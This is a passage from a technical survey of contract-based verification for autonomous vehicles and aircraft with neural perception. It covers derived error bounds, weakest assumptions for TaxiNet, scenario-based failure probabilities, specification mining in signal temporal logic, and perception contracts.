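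| 14 | 23.3 | 25.3 |
| 18 | 36.0 | 12.2 |
| 20 | 43.3 | 4.7 |
| 22 | 51.3 | −3.5 |

Near 20 metres per second, each extra metre per second reduces the permitted error by almost 4 metres, and at about 21.2 the permitted error reaches zero. The negative figure at 22 means that even a perfect network would trigger the brakes too late. (The brakes' contract covers speeds only up to 20, so this figure applies only if they work equally well at 22.) More training can't fix this, so someone has to raise the braking threshold or keep the car below the speed limit in the contract.

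The condition restricts only overestimates. A network that always reports a distance of 0 metres satisfies it, but the car would never move. A derived guarantee is only as demanding as the system requirement behind it, so engineers also have to include requirements about usefulness. For example, if the car must not brake fully for an obstacle more than 60 metres away, the network must never report 50 metres or less at those distances. It can then underestimate the distance to an obstacle just over 60 metres away by about 10 metres at most.

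Limiting the error of every estimate to 4.7 metres is also stricter than safety requires. The controller keeps braking after a single estimate of 50 metres or less, so the car is safe if the network produces one such estimate while the true distance is at least 43.3 metres. Suppose the network reported 49 metres at a true distance of 60, and then 70 metres at a true distance of 45. The errors of 11 and 25 metres would both exceed the limit, but the car would stop in time because the first estimate triggered the brakes. The weakest sufficient guarantee is therefore a condition on the sequence of estimates. It is easy to find by hand for the braking car, but most systems need an algorithm.

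### The weakest assumption for a taxiing aircraft

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) develops such an algorithm and applies it to an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The system's 24-layer neural network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate the plane's distance from the centre line and its angle to the line. The controller then steers the plane straight ahead, left or right. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

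The method treats the camera and the network together as the unknown component. It models the controller and the plane's movement as a labelled transition system, a finite set of states connected by labelled steps. In the coarsest version, the plane is to the left of the line, near it (within 2.7 metres) or to the right, and it points left, roughly straight or right. This gives nine combinations of true position and heading, and nine possible estimates. The controller turns each estimate into one of three commands.

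1. Check the model with perfect estimates. If the plane could still leave the taxiway, the fault would lie in the controller. The researchers' tool found no such fault.
2. Allow any estimate in any position, however wrong, and find all the ways in which the plane can become unsafe.
3. Trace each failure back to the last estimate before it. An estimate counts as an error if the plane can become unsafe before the next estimate arrives.
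4. Merge the histories that look the same from the information available. If any of the merged histories is unsafe, treat them all as unsafe.
5. Remove the errors. The remaining transition system accepts the safe sequences, and places no restriction on sequences that the controller and plane could never produce.

The result is the weakest assumption about the camera and network that the controller and plane require. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that the modelled plane stays safe if and only if the camera and network satisfy this assumption. The proof doesn't involve analysing the network, so it holds for any network. It also holds in any weather and lighting, because the model already allows the estimates to be arbitrarily wrong.

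The model shows which estimation errors can make the plane unsafe. No single estimate can do so when the plane is near the line and pointing straight. But if a wrong estimate there makes the controller turn right, the plane moves to the right of the line and points right, so the next command must be a left turn. Three of the nine estimates produce a left turn: the correct one, "right of the line and pointing straight", and "near the line and pointing right". The other six would take the plane off the taxiway or past the permitted angle.

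Păsăreanu and colleagues call a condition of this form, which lists the acceptable estimates for one true position, a local specification. They show that a network that meets all the local specifications also satisfies the weakest assumption. Testers can check a local specification on single labelled pictures instead of whole sequences, and it allows wrong estimates that still lead to a safe command. In the study's published model of TaxiNet's errors, a plane to the right of the line and pointing right gets a fully correct estimate only 31% of the time, but an acceptable one 74% of the time. Ordinary accuracy therefore makes the network look much worse than it is for this purpose, although about a quarter of its estimates in that position are still dangerous.

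The assumptions were small enough for people to read. With the nine estimates, the model of the controller and plane had 99 states, and the assumption had 7. The researchers then kept the three heading values but divided the distance from the line more finely. With 101 bands, which gives 303 possible estimates, the model grew to 92,709 states and the assumption to only 301. The computation took 82 seconds on a laptop, up from 3 seconds with 51 bands. A car among other traffic would need many more variables, and Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that the number of states can grow too fast for the method.

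These sizes are for a version of the assumption that mentions only the estimates, because a plane in operation does not know its true position. This version is stricter, since the estimates have to be safe for every true position that could accompany them. The researchers used TaxiNet's results on 11,108 images to calculate how likely the network is to violate this assumption. For both a less accurate and a more accurate version of the network, the probability approached 1 as the journey got longer, but it rose much more slowly for the more accurate one. The method had therefore produced a precise, proven requirement that the network was almost certain to violate on a long enough journey, although a violation does not always put the plane in danger.

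### A required detection rate

Most networks sometimes make a dangerous error, so a requirement on how often the network is right may be more realistic. Incer and colleagues used Pacti's quotient to compute such a requirement for an object detector. In their example, a car approaches a crosswalk that has a pedestrian, some other object or nothing on it, and the car should stop only for a pedestrian. The car has a separate controller for each case and uses the detector's output to choose one at every step.

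To get the controllers' contracts, Incer and colleagues calculated how the car's chance of behaving correctly depends on the detector's true positive rates. A true positive rate is the share of cases of one class that the detector recognises. If the rate for pedestrians is p, the car meets its pedestrian requirement with a probability of at least 1.58p − 0.622. The system contract demands a probability of at least 0.99(1 − 0.1d), where d is the distance to the crosswalk, between 1 and 10. The first expression has to be at least as large as the second, which gives

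p ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d

The detector must therefore recognise about 96% of pedestrians at a distance of 1 and about 70% at a distance of 5. It must also recognise at least 60% at every distance, because the controller's contract assumes this. For an empty crosswalk, the corresponding formula never requires more than 28%, so the only effective requirement is again an assumed minimum of 60%. These minimums come from the range of rates over which the researchers calculated the controllers' behaviour. The controllers' contracts do not cover a detector that falls below them, but such a detector is not necessarily unsafe.

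Developers can compare these figures directly with a detector's results on a test set, which is harder with a condition on sequences. However, the figures depend on a system requirement that Incer and colleagues chose for illustration. It lets the car fail its pedestrian requirement 11% of the time at a distance of 1 and requires no success at all at a distance of 10. The quotient follows correctly from the chosen system requirement, but this doesn't show that the requirement is acceptable.

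### Contracts that a solver can check

Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that TaxiNet and its camera satisfy the derived assumption, because the network is large and nobody can model the camera and its surroundings precisely. A solver can check some other guarantees on the network itself. *Robustness Contracts for Scalable Verification of Neural Network-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Naik and Nuzzo, 2020) introduced contracts whose assumption and guarantee both concern closeness. In a simple case, the contract assumes that an input is within a distance δ of a reference input and guarantees that the output is within ε of the reference output. Different measures of closeness give different kinds of robustness, many of which researchers had previously defined separately. The contracts apply to perception networks and to controllers that learn by trial and error.

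To check a contract, a solver searches for an input that satisfies the assumption and violates the guarantee. For the class of contracts that Naik and Nuzzo's algorithm handles, the search is sound and complete, meaning that it finds a violation if there is one and otherwise proves that there is none. *High-Assurance Design of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Deep Contracts* (Nuzzo, 2021) describes how to connect such a result to a whole control system. A robustness contract limits how much a perception error can change a learned controller's commands. A separate proof of input-to-state stability, the property that limited disturbances cause only limited deviations, then establishes a limit on how far the system can deviate.

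For the braking car, suppose the network overestimates the distance by 1.5 metres on one picture, and a solver proves that no picture within δ of it changes the estimate by more than 3 metres. The error on all those pictures is then at most 4.5 metres, within the permitted 4.7. This is evidence about the network itself, which a derivation from the brakes and controller cannot supply. But it covers only pictures within δ of one for which somebody has measured the true distance. A picture of a new street, or of the same street at dusk, usually differs from every such reference picture by far more than δ.

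Proofs about a network are more useful when its inputs are a few meaningful numbers. In 2024 Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer introduced VerSAILLE, a method for neural networks that act as controllers. It starts from a control model already proved safe and uses existing network verification tools to extend the guarantee to the neural controller, even over unlimited time. If a neural network replaced the braking car's controller, its inputs would be distance and speed, so engineers could write "brake whenever the estimate is 50 metres or less" directly in terms of those inputs. They cannot do this for the image network, because its inputs are pixels.

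### What the derivation takes for granted

The derived guarantee also holds only if the assumptions about the other components are true. The limit of 4.7 metres relies on brakes that slow the car by at least 6 metres per second every second. If worn brakes achieve only 5.26, the permitted error falls to zero, so a network that meets its contract could still cause a collision. In the taxiing model, the plane likewise never moves more than one band sideways in a single step, so the proof does not cover a plane that slides further on a wet surface. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (2025) describes contracts that also draw on image data, but they still need models of the controller and the vehicle.

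Those models are hard to build. Pinto, Corso and Schmerling (2023), in *Leveraging Compositional Methods for Modeling and Verification of an Autonomous Taxi System*, tried to derive contracts for a more complete system, in which an aircraft travels from its gate to the runway. The aircraft must follow the centre line, stop at the lines where aircraft must wait, and respect limits on speed and acceleration. The researchers divided these requirements among four components, which choose a route, plan the movement along it, follow the plan, and estimate the aircraft's position. At each level they aimed to show that the smaller contracts together refined the larger one.

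The contract for the position estimator comes from adding its error to the controller's. If the controller keeps the estimated position within 5 metres of the planned path, and the true position is within 3 metres of the estimate, the true position is within 8 metres of the path. These figures are invented, but the researchers use the same rule. The estimator's error can therefore be as large as the permitted deviation minus the controller's error. A more accurate controller allows a less accurate estimator, so engineers have some choice about which to improve.

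Pinto and colleagues found the modelling slow even for this simplified system, partly because they had to define basic concepts such as routes and trajectories from scratch. They modelled the order of events and the properties of the data in different languages, and had no formal way to combine the results. A changed requirement could also undo much of the work. If the aircraft has to avoid unexpected obstacles, it may need to slow down or abandon its planned path, and the components that plan the path and the route then need that information. This changes the contracts for several components, and possibly the signals between them.

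Engineers can require a component to find the centre line and compute the aircraft's distance from it. But Pinto and colleagues could not refine this requirement further, into a relation between a camera image and the correct distance, so developers have to train a network on some examples and test it on others. Testers can check the 4.7-metre limit wherever they have measured the true distance, but they cannot prove that it holds for every image the contract's assumption allows.

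Pinto and colleagues concluded that a network of this kind satisfies its contract only with some probability. The tests support that probability only for the part of the assumed environment they cover, and it may be lower in the rest. Engineers need to carry these probabilities up through every level of refinement to find out how likely the aircraft is to meet its requirements. The researchers listed the lack of methods and tools for doing this among the gaps they found.

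### When the network does not meet its contract

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) object to contract-based methods because an absolute contract gives no measure of the danger once the network breaks it. They instead use how often the network is wrong to calculate the probability that the system fails.

They returned to TaxiNet and split Boeing's images into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones, and many of its errors on dark images were systematic. When the plane was centred and straight, the network got 964 bright images right and mistook 44 for a plane that was centred but turned to one side. Among the dark images, it got 499 right and made the same mistake on 621.

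For each kind of lighting, the researchers turned the counts into a table that gives the chance of each possible estimate for each true position of the plane. They combined this table with a model of the controller and the plane's movement to produce a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. The plane fails if it ends up more than 8 metres from the line or more than 35 degrees off course.

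A scenario is a kind of lighting that lasts for a fixed time, here 20 steps. The researchers summarise each scenario with a list b and a table A. For each starting position, b contains the probability of failing during the scenario, and A contains the probability of finishing in each safe position. If a scenario with summary (A₁, b₁) is followed by one with summary (A₂, b₂), the failure probabilities are b₁ + A₁b₂, because the plane either fails in the first scenario or survives it and fails in the second. Computing the summaries for both case studies in the paper took about seven minutes, and analysing all the reported sequences then took less than 0.2 seconds.

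The table gives the highest probability of failure over two scenarios if the plane has at least a 90% chance of starting centred and straight.

| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| Bright and dark images pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled figure comes from a single table of errors for all the images, as in earlier work on TaxiNet. It overstates the risk of a journey in bright light by a factor of ten and badly understates the risk in the dark. A contract writer would naturally add bright light to the network's assumption, but the calculated failure rate would still be 3% over 40 steps, which is far too high for an aircraft.

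Operators often cannot predict the order of lighting conditions, so Watson and colleagues also prove a rule that covers every order. It requires a condition on the plane's likely positions at the start of a scenario, such as that the plane is probably close to the line. Suppose every scenario that starts under this condition has a failure probability of at most ε, and the condition holds again at the end whenever the plane survives. Then k scenarios in any order have a failure probability of at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. For bright light alone, they found a suitable condition with ε = 0.01, which limits the risk over ten scenarios to 9.6%. For any mixture of bright and dark, ε was 0.306, which gives a limit of 84% after only five scenarios.

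The method found a different weakness in a simulated model racing car that senses the track with a laser scanner. The highest failure probability was 0.069 for four right turns in a row and 0.338 for four left turns. The researchers proved that the car never fails on straight track of any length if it starts from a suitable position. They suggest that such a car might be acceptable on a clockwise circuit but needs more work before it drives counterclockwise. An engineer could express that restriction as an assumption about the track.

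Watson and colleagues advise readers to treat the computed probabilities cautiously, because the models are highly simplified. They also assume that the chance of each estimate depends only on the lighting and the plane's current position, so an error at one step doesn't make an error at the next more likely. This assumption can matter a great deal. Suppose the braking car's network is usually accurate to 2 metres but makes a huge overestimate at one reading in a hundred. One such error at the critical moment delays braking by 2 metres, which is harmless because the car has 2.7 metres to spare. Two in a row can cause a collision. If the errors are independent, this happens in about one approach in 10,000. If they come from a low sun that dazzles the camera for several seconds, nearly every first error leads to a second, and the figure is close to one in 100.

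## Mining contracts from recorded behaviour

The braking car's brakes and controller determine its limit of 4.7 metres on overestimates at 20 metres per second. Specification mining instead starts from recordings of the network's actual errors. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026) defines the problem as finding a formula that every trace in a given positive set satisfies and every trace in a given negative set violates. A contract needs one formula for the assumption and one for the guarantee, and engineers can mine either or both.

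Mining can also save the work of writing contracts by hand for older systems. *Data-driven safety specification with Contract Mining* (2024), a thesis proposal from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, considers systems that have proved reliable in operation and that a manufacturer now wants to use in a safety-critical function.

### The procedure

1. Choose the signals. A mined formula can mention only what somebody recorded. If the test car had no light sensor, no algorithm could discover that the network fails in the dark.
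2. Choose a template or a grammar. A template is a formula with blanks for the numbers, such as "the overestimate is always at most c metres". A grammar lists the signals and operators from which the algorithm may build formulas of its own.
3. Label the traces. The system's requirement usually supplies the labels. A drive is good if the network's overestimate never exceeded 4.7 metres, and bad otherwise.
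4. Fit the formula. The algorithm looks for a structure and numbers that agree with the labels.
5. Search for counterexamples. A program called a falsifier looks for a new trace that satisfies the mined assumption but violates the requirement. If it finds one, the trace joins the data and the algorithm returns to step 4.

Fitting takes a lot of computation if the algorithm also has to find the formula's structure. *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde, 2023) studies the search for the smallest formula that separates two sets of traces. Even for formulas built only from "next" and "and", no fast algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the smallest one unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Practical tools therefore rely on shortcuts. GR1MINE (*Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces*) tries simple formulas before complex ones and returns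 the first that fits. Its results are in GR(1) form, which Pacti can now compose.

Timing makes the search harder. Suppose the brakes engage 0.3 seconds after the command in one recording and 0.9 seconds after in another. The events and their order are identical, so a formula without numerical times cannot distinguish the recordings. *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics* (2026) handles such cases by converting the timed mining problem into an untimed one, for which efficient tools already exist.

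### Signal temporal logic and its robustness score

Most work on mining specifications for physical systems uses signal temporal logic (STL). An STL formula applies operators to comparisons between a signal and a number, such as "deceleration is at least 6". The operators are "and", "or" and "not", plus the temporal operators "always", "eventually" and "until", each of which can be limited to a time interval.

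A trace either satisfies an STL formula or violates it, but STL also has a robustness score, which approximates how far the trace is from the boundary between the two. The score is positive when the trace satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it. *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models* (Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and Puranic, 2020) gives the standard rules for computing this score.

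| Formula | Robustness score |
|---|---|
| x is at least c | x − c |
| x is at most c | c − x |
| not φ | The score of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ and ψ | The smaller of the two scores |
| φ or ψ | The larger of the two scores |
| always φ | The smallest score of φ in the interval |
| eventually φ | The largest score of φ in the interval |

Suppose the network overestimates the distance by 1.7, 3.9, 5.6, 6.1 and 4.8 metres at five successive readings. Subtracting each overestimate from a limit of 4.7 metres gives scores of 3.0, 0.8, −0.9, −1.4 and −0.1. "The overestimate is always at most 4.7 metres" takes the lowest score, −1.4, and "the overestimate is eventually at most 4.7 metres" takes the highest, 3.0.

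A fitting algorithm can use the score to measure progress, because a rise from −1.4 to −0.2 is an improvement even though the trace still violates the formula. But the score depends on units. If a formula combines a distance in metres with a deceleration in metres per second squared, the rule for "and" takes the smaller number regardless of what it measures. Miners can reduce this problem by first rescaling every signal to between 0 and 1.

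### Fitting a bound to six drives

The following data are invented. Each drive has five readings at 20 metres per second, and the last column gives the robustness score for "the overestimate is always at most 4.7 metres".

| Drive | Light (lux) | Rain (mm per hour) | Overestimates (m) | Largest (m) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 0 | 0.4, 1.1, 0.8, 1.6, 0.9 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| B | 12,000 | 0 | −0.5, 0.3, 2.2, 1.0, 0.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
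| C | 8,000 | 0 | 1.2, 0.9, 1.4, 0.2, −0.3 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| D | 5,000 | 0 | 0.6, 1.9, 1.5, 1.8, 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| E | 300 | 4 | 1.7, 3.9, 5.6, 6.1, 4.8 | 6.1 | −1.4 |
| F | 150 | 6 | 2.4, 5.2, 3.0, 7.3, 5.9 | 7.3 | −2.6 |

The template for the guarantee is "the overestimate is always at most c metres". The smallest c that fits all six drives is 7.3, which is more than the car can tolerate. If an assumption excludes drives E and F, the smallest c is 2.2, from the third reading of drive B. Raising c never turns a satisfied formula into a violated one. For harder templates with this property, a program can find the smallest c by binary search.

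Any bound c from 2.2 to 4.7 metres fits the four good drives and keeps the car safe. The tight bound of 2.2 is more useful to the other engineers, who could lower the braking threshold from 50 metres to 48 so that the car brakes for fewer distant objects. However, an overestimate of 2.3 metres on the next drive would violate it. The loose bound of 4.7 allows 2.5 metres more error, and its only drawback is that the engineers could not lower the threshold. The chance that a new drive violates either bound depends on how many drives the engineers recorded and how they chose them.

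A cautious engineer would pair a loose guarantee with a strict assumption, because a looser assumption makes the contract apply in more conditions.

### Two contracts that fit the same drives

The assumption has to separate drives A to D from drives E and F. Both "the light is always at least 2,000 lux" and "the rain never exceeds 1 millimetre per hour" do this perfectly. Combined with the guarantee of 2.2 metres, the first gives a daylight contract and the second a dry-weather contract. All six drives satisfy both contracts, since E and F fall outside both assumptions.

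On a dry night, the daylight contract guarantees nothing, but the dry-weather contract guarantees an overestimate of at most 2.2 metres. Suppose that darkness caused the errors in drives E and F, and that the network overestimates by 6 metres on a dry night. In the worst case, the network estimates just above 50 metres when the true distance is 44, and does not trigger the brakes. The car travels another 2 metres before the next reading, so the brake command comes at 42 metres. The car hits the obstacle at 4 metres per second because it needs 43.3 metres to stop. The brakes have still met their contract, because the road is dry. If raindrops on the lens caused the errors instead, the dry-weather contract is correct and the daylight contract fails on a wet afternoon.

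A better algorithm cannot determine whether the contract should assume daylight or dry weather, because the recordings contain no dry nights or wet afternoons. Preferring short formulas doesn't help either, because the two assumptions are equally short. Engineers could assume both, so that the contract covers only conditions like those in the good drives. This is the safest contract the data support, but it excludes every night drive, even if the network works well in the dark.

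### Three studies from 2020

Three studies from 2020 mined assumptions and then looked for counterexamples to them. Mohammadinejad and colleagues' algorithm takes a simulated component and a requirement on its outputs, and looks for an STL formula about the inputs that ensures the requirement is met. It tries formula templates in order of length. For each template, it fills the blanks with a few combinations of numbers and calculates every trace's robustness score for each combination. A decision tree then sorts the traces using thresholds on these scores, and the algorithm converts the tree into an STL formula.

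The scores are essential to this method. When the researchers trained an ordinary decision tree on the raw readings of two signals, one following the other after a delay, the tree grew to 179 nodes and did no better than guessing. A short STL formula about the delay classified the same data easily.

In a model of an automatic transmission, the engine was required never to exceed 4,500 revolutions per minute and the car never to exceed 120 miles per hour. From 300 training traces, the algorithm took 28 seconds to find the assumption that the throttle stays below 40.4 between times 240 and 480. This assumption classified 98% of 300 test traces correctly. An assumption is supposed to rule out every failure, so this falls short, though it would be a good score for a classifier. The formula also doesn't limit the throttle before time 240, although the requirement applies throughout, so it may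 reflect the choice of throttle traces as much as the engine.

In another test, the researchers built the component themselves, so they knew what condition the algorithm should learn. The component's output was too large if the second input fell below zero within 3 seconds of the first. After 101 minutes, the algorithm learned that the second input must stay non-negative for 5 seconds rather than 3, yet it classified every training and test trace correctly. The researchers suggest that both numbers fitted the training data because it contained no cases with a delay between 3 and 5 seconds.

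The counterexample search could not have corrected this error. It looks for inputs that satisfy the assumption and still cause a failure, so it can expose an assumption that is too loose. An assumption that is too strict passes because the inputs it allows cause no failures. To discover that the extra 2 seconds are unnecessary, someone would have to test inputs that the assumption excludes.

EPIcuRus, which Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues presented in *Mining Assumptions for Software Components using Machine Learning* (2020), checks its results more thoroughly. It generates test inputs for a component modelled in the engineering language Simulink, labels each test a pass or a failure, and learns a decision tree from the results. A model checker, which examines all possible inputs instead of a sample, then tries to prove that the component meets its requirement under the assumption derived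 from the tree. If the proof fails, EPIcuRus generates more tests near the boundary between passes and failures. Within an hour, this strategy produced a valid assumption for 78% of the requirements, compared with 65% for uniformly random tests.

The model checker also limits where the method applies. The researchers began with 92 requirements for 11 industrial models, and the checker could not handle 27 of them. It proved that 46 held for every input and that one failed for every input, so these needed no assumption. Over repeated runs, EPIcuRus found an assumption for each of the remaining 18. Some of the proofs may cover only a limited period, because the researchers also accepted results that showed no violation up to a certain time.

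A decision tree of this kind compares one input at a time with a number, which can make an assumption stricter than necessary. At 18 metres per second, the braking car tolerates an overestimate of up to 12.2 metres, and at 14 metres per second it tolerates up to 25.3. A tree might produce the assumption "speed at most 18 and overestimate at most 12.2". This assumption is safe, but it excludes an overestimate of 20 metres at 14 metres per second, which is also safe. A formula must combine speed and overestimate to describe the whole safe region.

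*Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues, 2021) learns such formulas with genetic programming instead of a decision tree, repeatedly varying and recombining candidate formulas. Genetic programming found a provably sound assumption in 31 of 32 cases, compared with 26 for decision trees and 22 for random search. The researchers also applied it to the component that controls a satellite's orientation, for which the engineers' own assumption has ten terms. The mined assumption came close to the engineers' only when the researchers did not require a proof. Requiring one produced a simpler and stricter assumption after about six hours. Even with a precise model of the component, the researchers had to choose between an assumption they could prove and one that covered most of the safe conditions.

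Chen, Dathathri and colleagues (2020), in *Counter-example Guided Learning of Bounds on Environment Behavior*, mined an assumption about human drivers. In their scenario, a self-driving car moves into a lane where a human-driven car is approaching from behind, and the human can block the manoeuvre by accelerating. The researchers wanted an upper limit on this acceleration that depends on the two cars' positions and speeds.

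The positive examples came from a database of more than 50 million miles of ordinary driving, and a falsifier generated the negative ones. At first the falsifier could make the human driver accelerate as hard as physically possible, and it easily found ways to block the lane change. A classifier then learned a boundary that permitted all the recorded behaviour and excluded as much of the generated behaviour as possible. After four rounds the falsifier found no more failures. Removing the collision-avoidance rule from the car's controller allowed the falsifier to find a crash, so the learned limit had not excluded every dangerous situation.

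This method needs no recorded failures, but it is biased because it excludes behaviour that would defeat the controller unless that behaviour appears in the recordings. If one driver in a million accelerates hard to close a gap and the sample contains no such driver, the mined assumption will probably rule out such driving. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on how often new behaviour will fall outside the boundary, but their proof requires independent samples from a fixed distribution, and successive moments of one drive are closely related. The falsifier also works by sampling, so failing to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists.

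### When failures are rare

All three studies could generate as many failures as they needed. In *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring*, Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues (2025) instead worked with a fixed set of simulated drives in which failures were rare. In one task, a car steers by camera to follow another car and must stay between 5 and 15 metres behind it. In the other, it must change lanes to avoid hitting traffic cones. About 15% of the car-following drives and 5% of the lane-change drives were unsafe.

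The labels depended on true distances, which a car cannot measure on the road, so the mined formulas could use only observable signals, such as the number of black pixels in the image. The formulas also had to predict failures in advance, so the researchers removed the last 100 simulation steps from every drive. The algorithm started from a random formula, repeatedly replaced parts of it, and usually kept the changes that reduced the errors. It heavily penalised any formula that misclassified more than 70% of either the safe or the unsafe drives. The researchers mined ten formulas, each from 200 drives, and added up their robustness scores to reach a verdict.

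They compared the result with three earlier methods on 400 new drives for each task. The table shows the share of all drives each method classified correctly and the share of unsafe drives it detected.

| Method | Following: correct | Following: unsafe detected | Cones: correct | Cones: unsafe detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten formulas with summed scores | 95% | 77% | 93% | 96% |
| Vote among decision trees | 83% | 0% | 94% | 4% |
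| STL from a decision tree | 83% | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| STL from enumeration | 80% | 3% | 94% | 4% |

On the cone data, one earlier method classified more drives correctly than the new one, even though it detected no unsafe drives. It returned the formula "true", which every trace satisfies, so it labelled every drive safe. The earlier methods minimise the total number of errors, which is already low for "true" when most drives are safe. Anyone who mines a contract from mostly successful drives should therefore check how many failures it catches, because accuracy alone doesn't show this.

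Nesterini and colleagues also limited formulas to seven operators and comparisons to keep them readable, whereas the decision trees for the car-following task had between one and two hundred nodes. One mined formula requires that, from some point after step 321, the image always contains fewer than 38 black pixels. This makes sense in the simulation, where the lead car is black and dark objects on the road confuse the network. An engineer who reads the formula will also see that it might miss a white van. The same weakness could easily go unnoticed in a tree with 200 nodes.

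Readable formulas take longer to mine and are sometimes slightly less accurate. Mining the ten formulas for the following task took 16 hours, compared with about one hour for the decision trees. In a test on ship movements, Mohammadinejad and colleagues found a formula with two conditions that had an error rate of 1% on the test traces. A rival tool's formula had five nested conditions and an error rate of 0.7%. For a contract that several firms have to agree on, the shorter formula is probably worth the extra 0.3 percentage points of error.

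### Logs that contain no failures

A fleet's records may contain no failures. E. Mark Gold studied an abstract version of this problem in his 1967 paper *Language Identification in the Limit*. Its abstract (reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography) defines a language as a set of strings. A learner knows which class the language belongs to, receives information about the language in steps, and guesses its identity after each step. The class is learnable if, for every language in it, the guesses eventually stop changing and are correct. A specification can be treated as a language in this sense because it is the set of traces it permits, and each trace is a string of readings.

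Gold proved that positive examples alone are not enough if the class contains every finite language and at least one infinite language. The same argument applies to the braking car. Suppose the network's overestimates are either limited to some whole number of metres or unlimited. An adversary shows the learner drives with overestimates of up to 1 metre until the learner guesses "1 metre", which it must eventually do because that could be the true limit. The adversary then adds drives with overestimates of up to 2 metres until the guess changes to "2 metres", and so on. If this continues forever and every possible drive eventually appears, there is no limit, but the learner never settles on that answer. A learner that settles on "no limit" early is wrong whenever a limit exists. *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* describes this as a threat that the adversary maintains at every stage, since the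 language could be either the finite set seen so far or the infinite one.

Negative examples remove the obstacle, as Wikipedia's article *Language identification in the limit* explains. The learner can guess "no limit" until it receives a drive labelled impossible. If that drive has an overestimate of 6 metres, the limit must be below 6, and the learner can choose the smallest remaining value that fits the positive examples.

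In the braking example, a bad drive is a negative example for the assumption because it shows conditions that the assumption must exclude. Without drives E and F, the remaining four fit "at least 2,000 lux" and "no rain", but they also fit an assumption that permits all conditions. Another million drives on bright, dry days would fit all three assumptions equally well. A log without failures is evidence about the conditions it covers, but it cannot show where safe conditions end.

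Gold's theorem doesn't rule out mining from positive examples, because it concerns very broad classes of languages, while a miner that considers only formulas up to a certain size chooses from a finite set. The miner still needs a rule for choosing, and simplicity alone leads to a useless answer. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025), a survey of mining in linear temporal logic, notes that the smallest formula consistent with any set of positive examples is "true".

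The survey describes a remedy by Roy and co-authors, who look for the most specific formula instead. This formula must hold for every example and stay within a size limit, and no stronger formula may do both. One of their algorithms, in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (2022), generates negative examples to steer the search towards stronger formulas, but these are not observed failures. Applied to drives A to D, the rule would set the minimum light at 5,000 lux, the level in the darkest drive. One more recorded drive at 3,000 lux would have lowered the minimum to 3,000. The most specific formula is a cautious assumption because it describes the recorded conditions, but if it is used as a guarantee, its tight bound is the one the next drive is most likely to break.

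### Asking for the missing trace

The methods of Nesterini and colleagues and of Roy and co-authors learn passively, from whatever traces they receive, whereas an active learner chooses its next trace. The learner in Roy and Huang's *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) keeps a list of all the formulas, up to a certain size, that fit the labels so far. It picks two, constructs a trace that satisfies only one of them, and asks a teacher whether that trace is acceptable. The answer eliminates at least one formula, and often many more. If no such trace exists, the two formulas are equivalent and the learner drops one.

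In their example, a robot picks up objects and delivers them. One candidate formula requires that a delivery follow every pickup. Another also forbids a second pickup before the delivery. The learner presents a trace with two pickups and then a delivery, which the user can judge without reading a formula. When the user rejects the trace, the learner eliminates the first candidate.

Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 target formulas with a simulated teacher. The learner identified every target when it compared all the remaining candidates, of which there were up to 5.1 million. After ten initial traces, it needed an average of 6.2 more questions when it could construct any trace, and 2.5 in simulated environments, where only some sequences of events are possible. Hints in ordinary language, such as "the object should be delivered after a pickup", reduced the number of questions by up to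 16%.

These results apply to sequences of discrete events, not real-valued signals. For STL, Roy and Huang cite an earlier active learner by Linard and Tůmová, which converged in experiments but has no proof of convergence. The new method's guarantee also holds only if the right formula is among the candidates and the teacher's answers are correct.

To distinguish between the two contracts for the braking car, the engineers can test it on a dry night. The test drive serves as the teacher, but its results are less consistent than a person's answers because the network's error can vary between drives in the same light and weather. If the network overestimates the distance by 6 metres on the first dry night, the dry-weather contract is wrong and the engineers can discard it. If it overestimates by 1 metre, the result is consistent with the contract, but the engineers need more night drives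 before they can rely on it.

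## Learning a contract for a perception network from labelled images

A limit derived from the braking car's requirements does not account for the errors the network makes, and a mined limit may be looser than the car can tolerate. A perception contract combines the two approaches. It gives a set of permitted estimates for each true state, chosen so that acting on any of them preserves the system's invariant. An algorithm can fit the contract to a network's estimates on labelled images, while a solver checks that every permitted estimate is safe to act on.

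### Conformance and correctness

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) defines a perception contract as a function M that assigns a set of permitted estimates M(x) to each true state x. Let R be the invariant, g the controller and f the system's dynamics. Let h(x, e) be the network's estimate in state x and environment e, where e covers conditions such as lighting and weather. The contract must meet two conditions.

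- Conformance: for every state x in R and every environment e in a stated range, the estimate h(x, e) is in M(x).
- Correctness: for every state x in R and every estimate y in M(x), the next state f(x, g(y)) is in R.

If both conditions hold and the system starts in R, it stays in R, because at each step the network produces a permitted estimate and acting on that estimate leads to another state in R. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) prove a more general version in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*. Their version also requires the engineers' model of the surroundings to include every way the real surroundings can behave.

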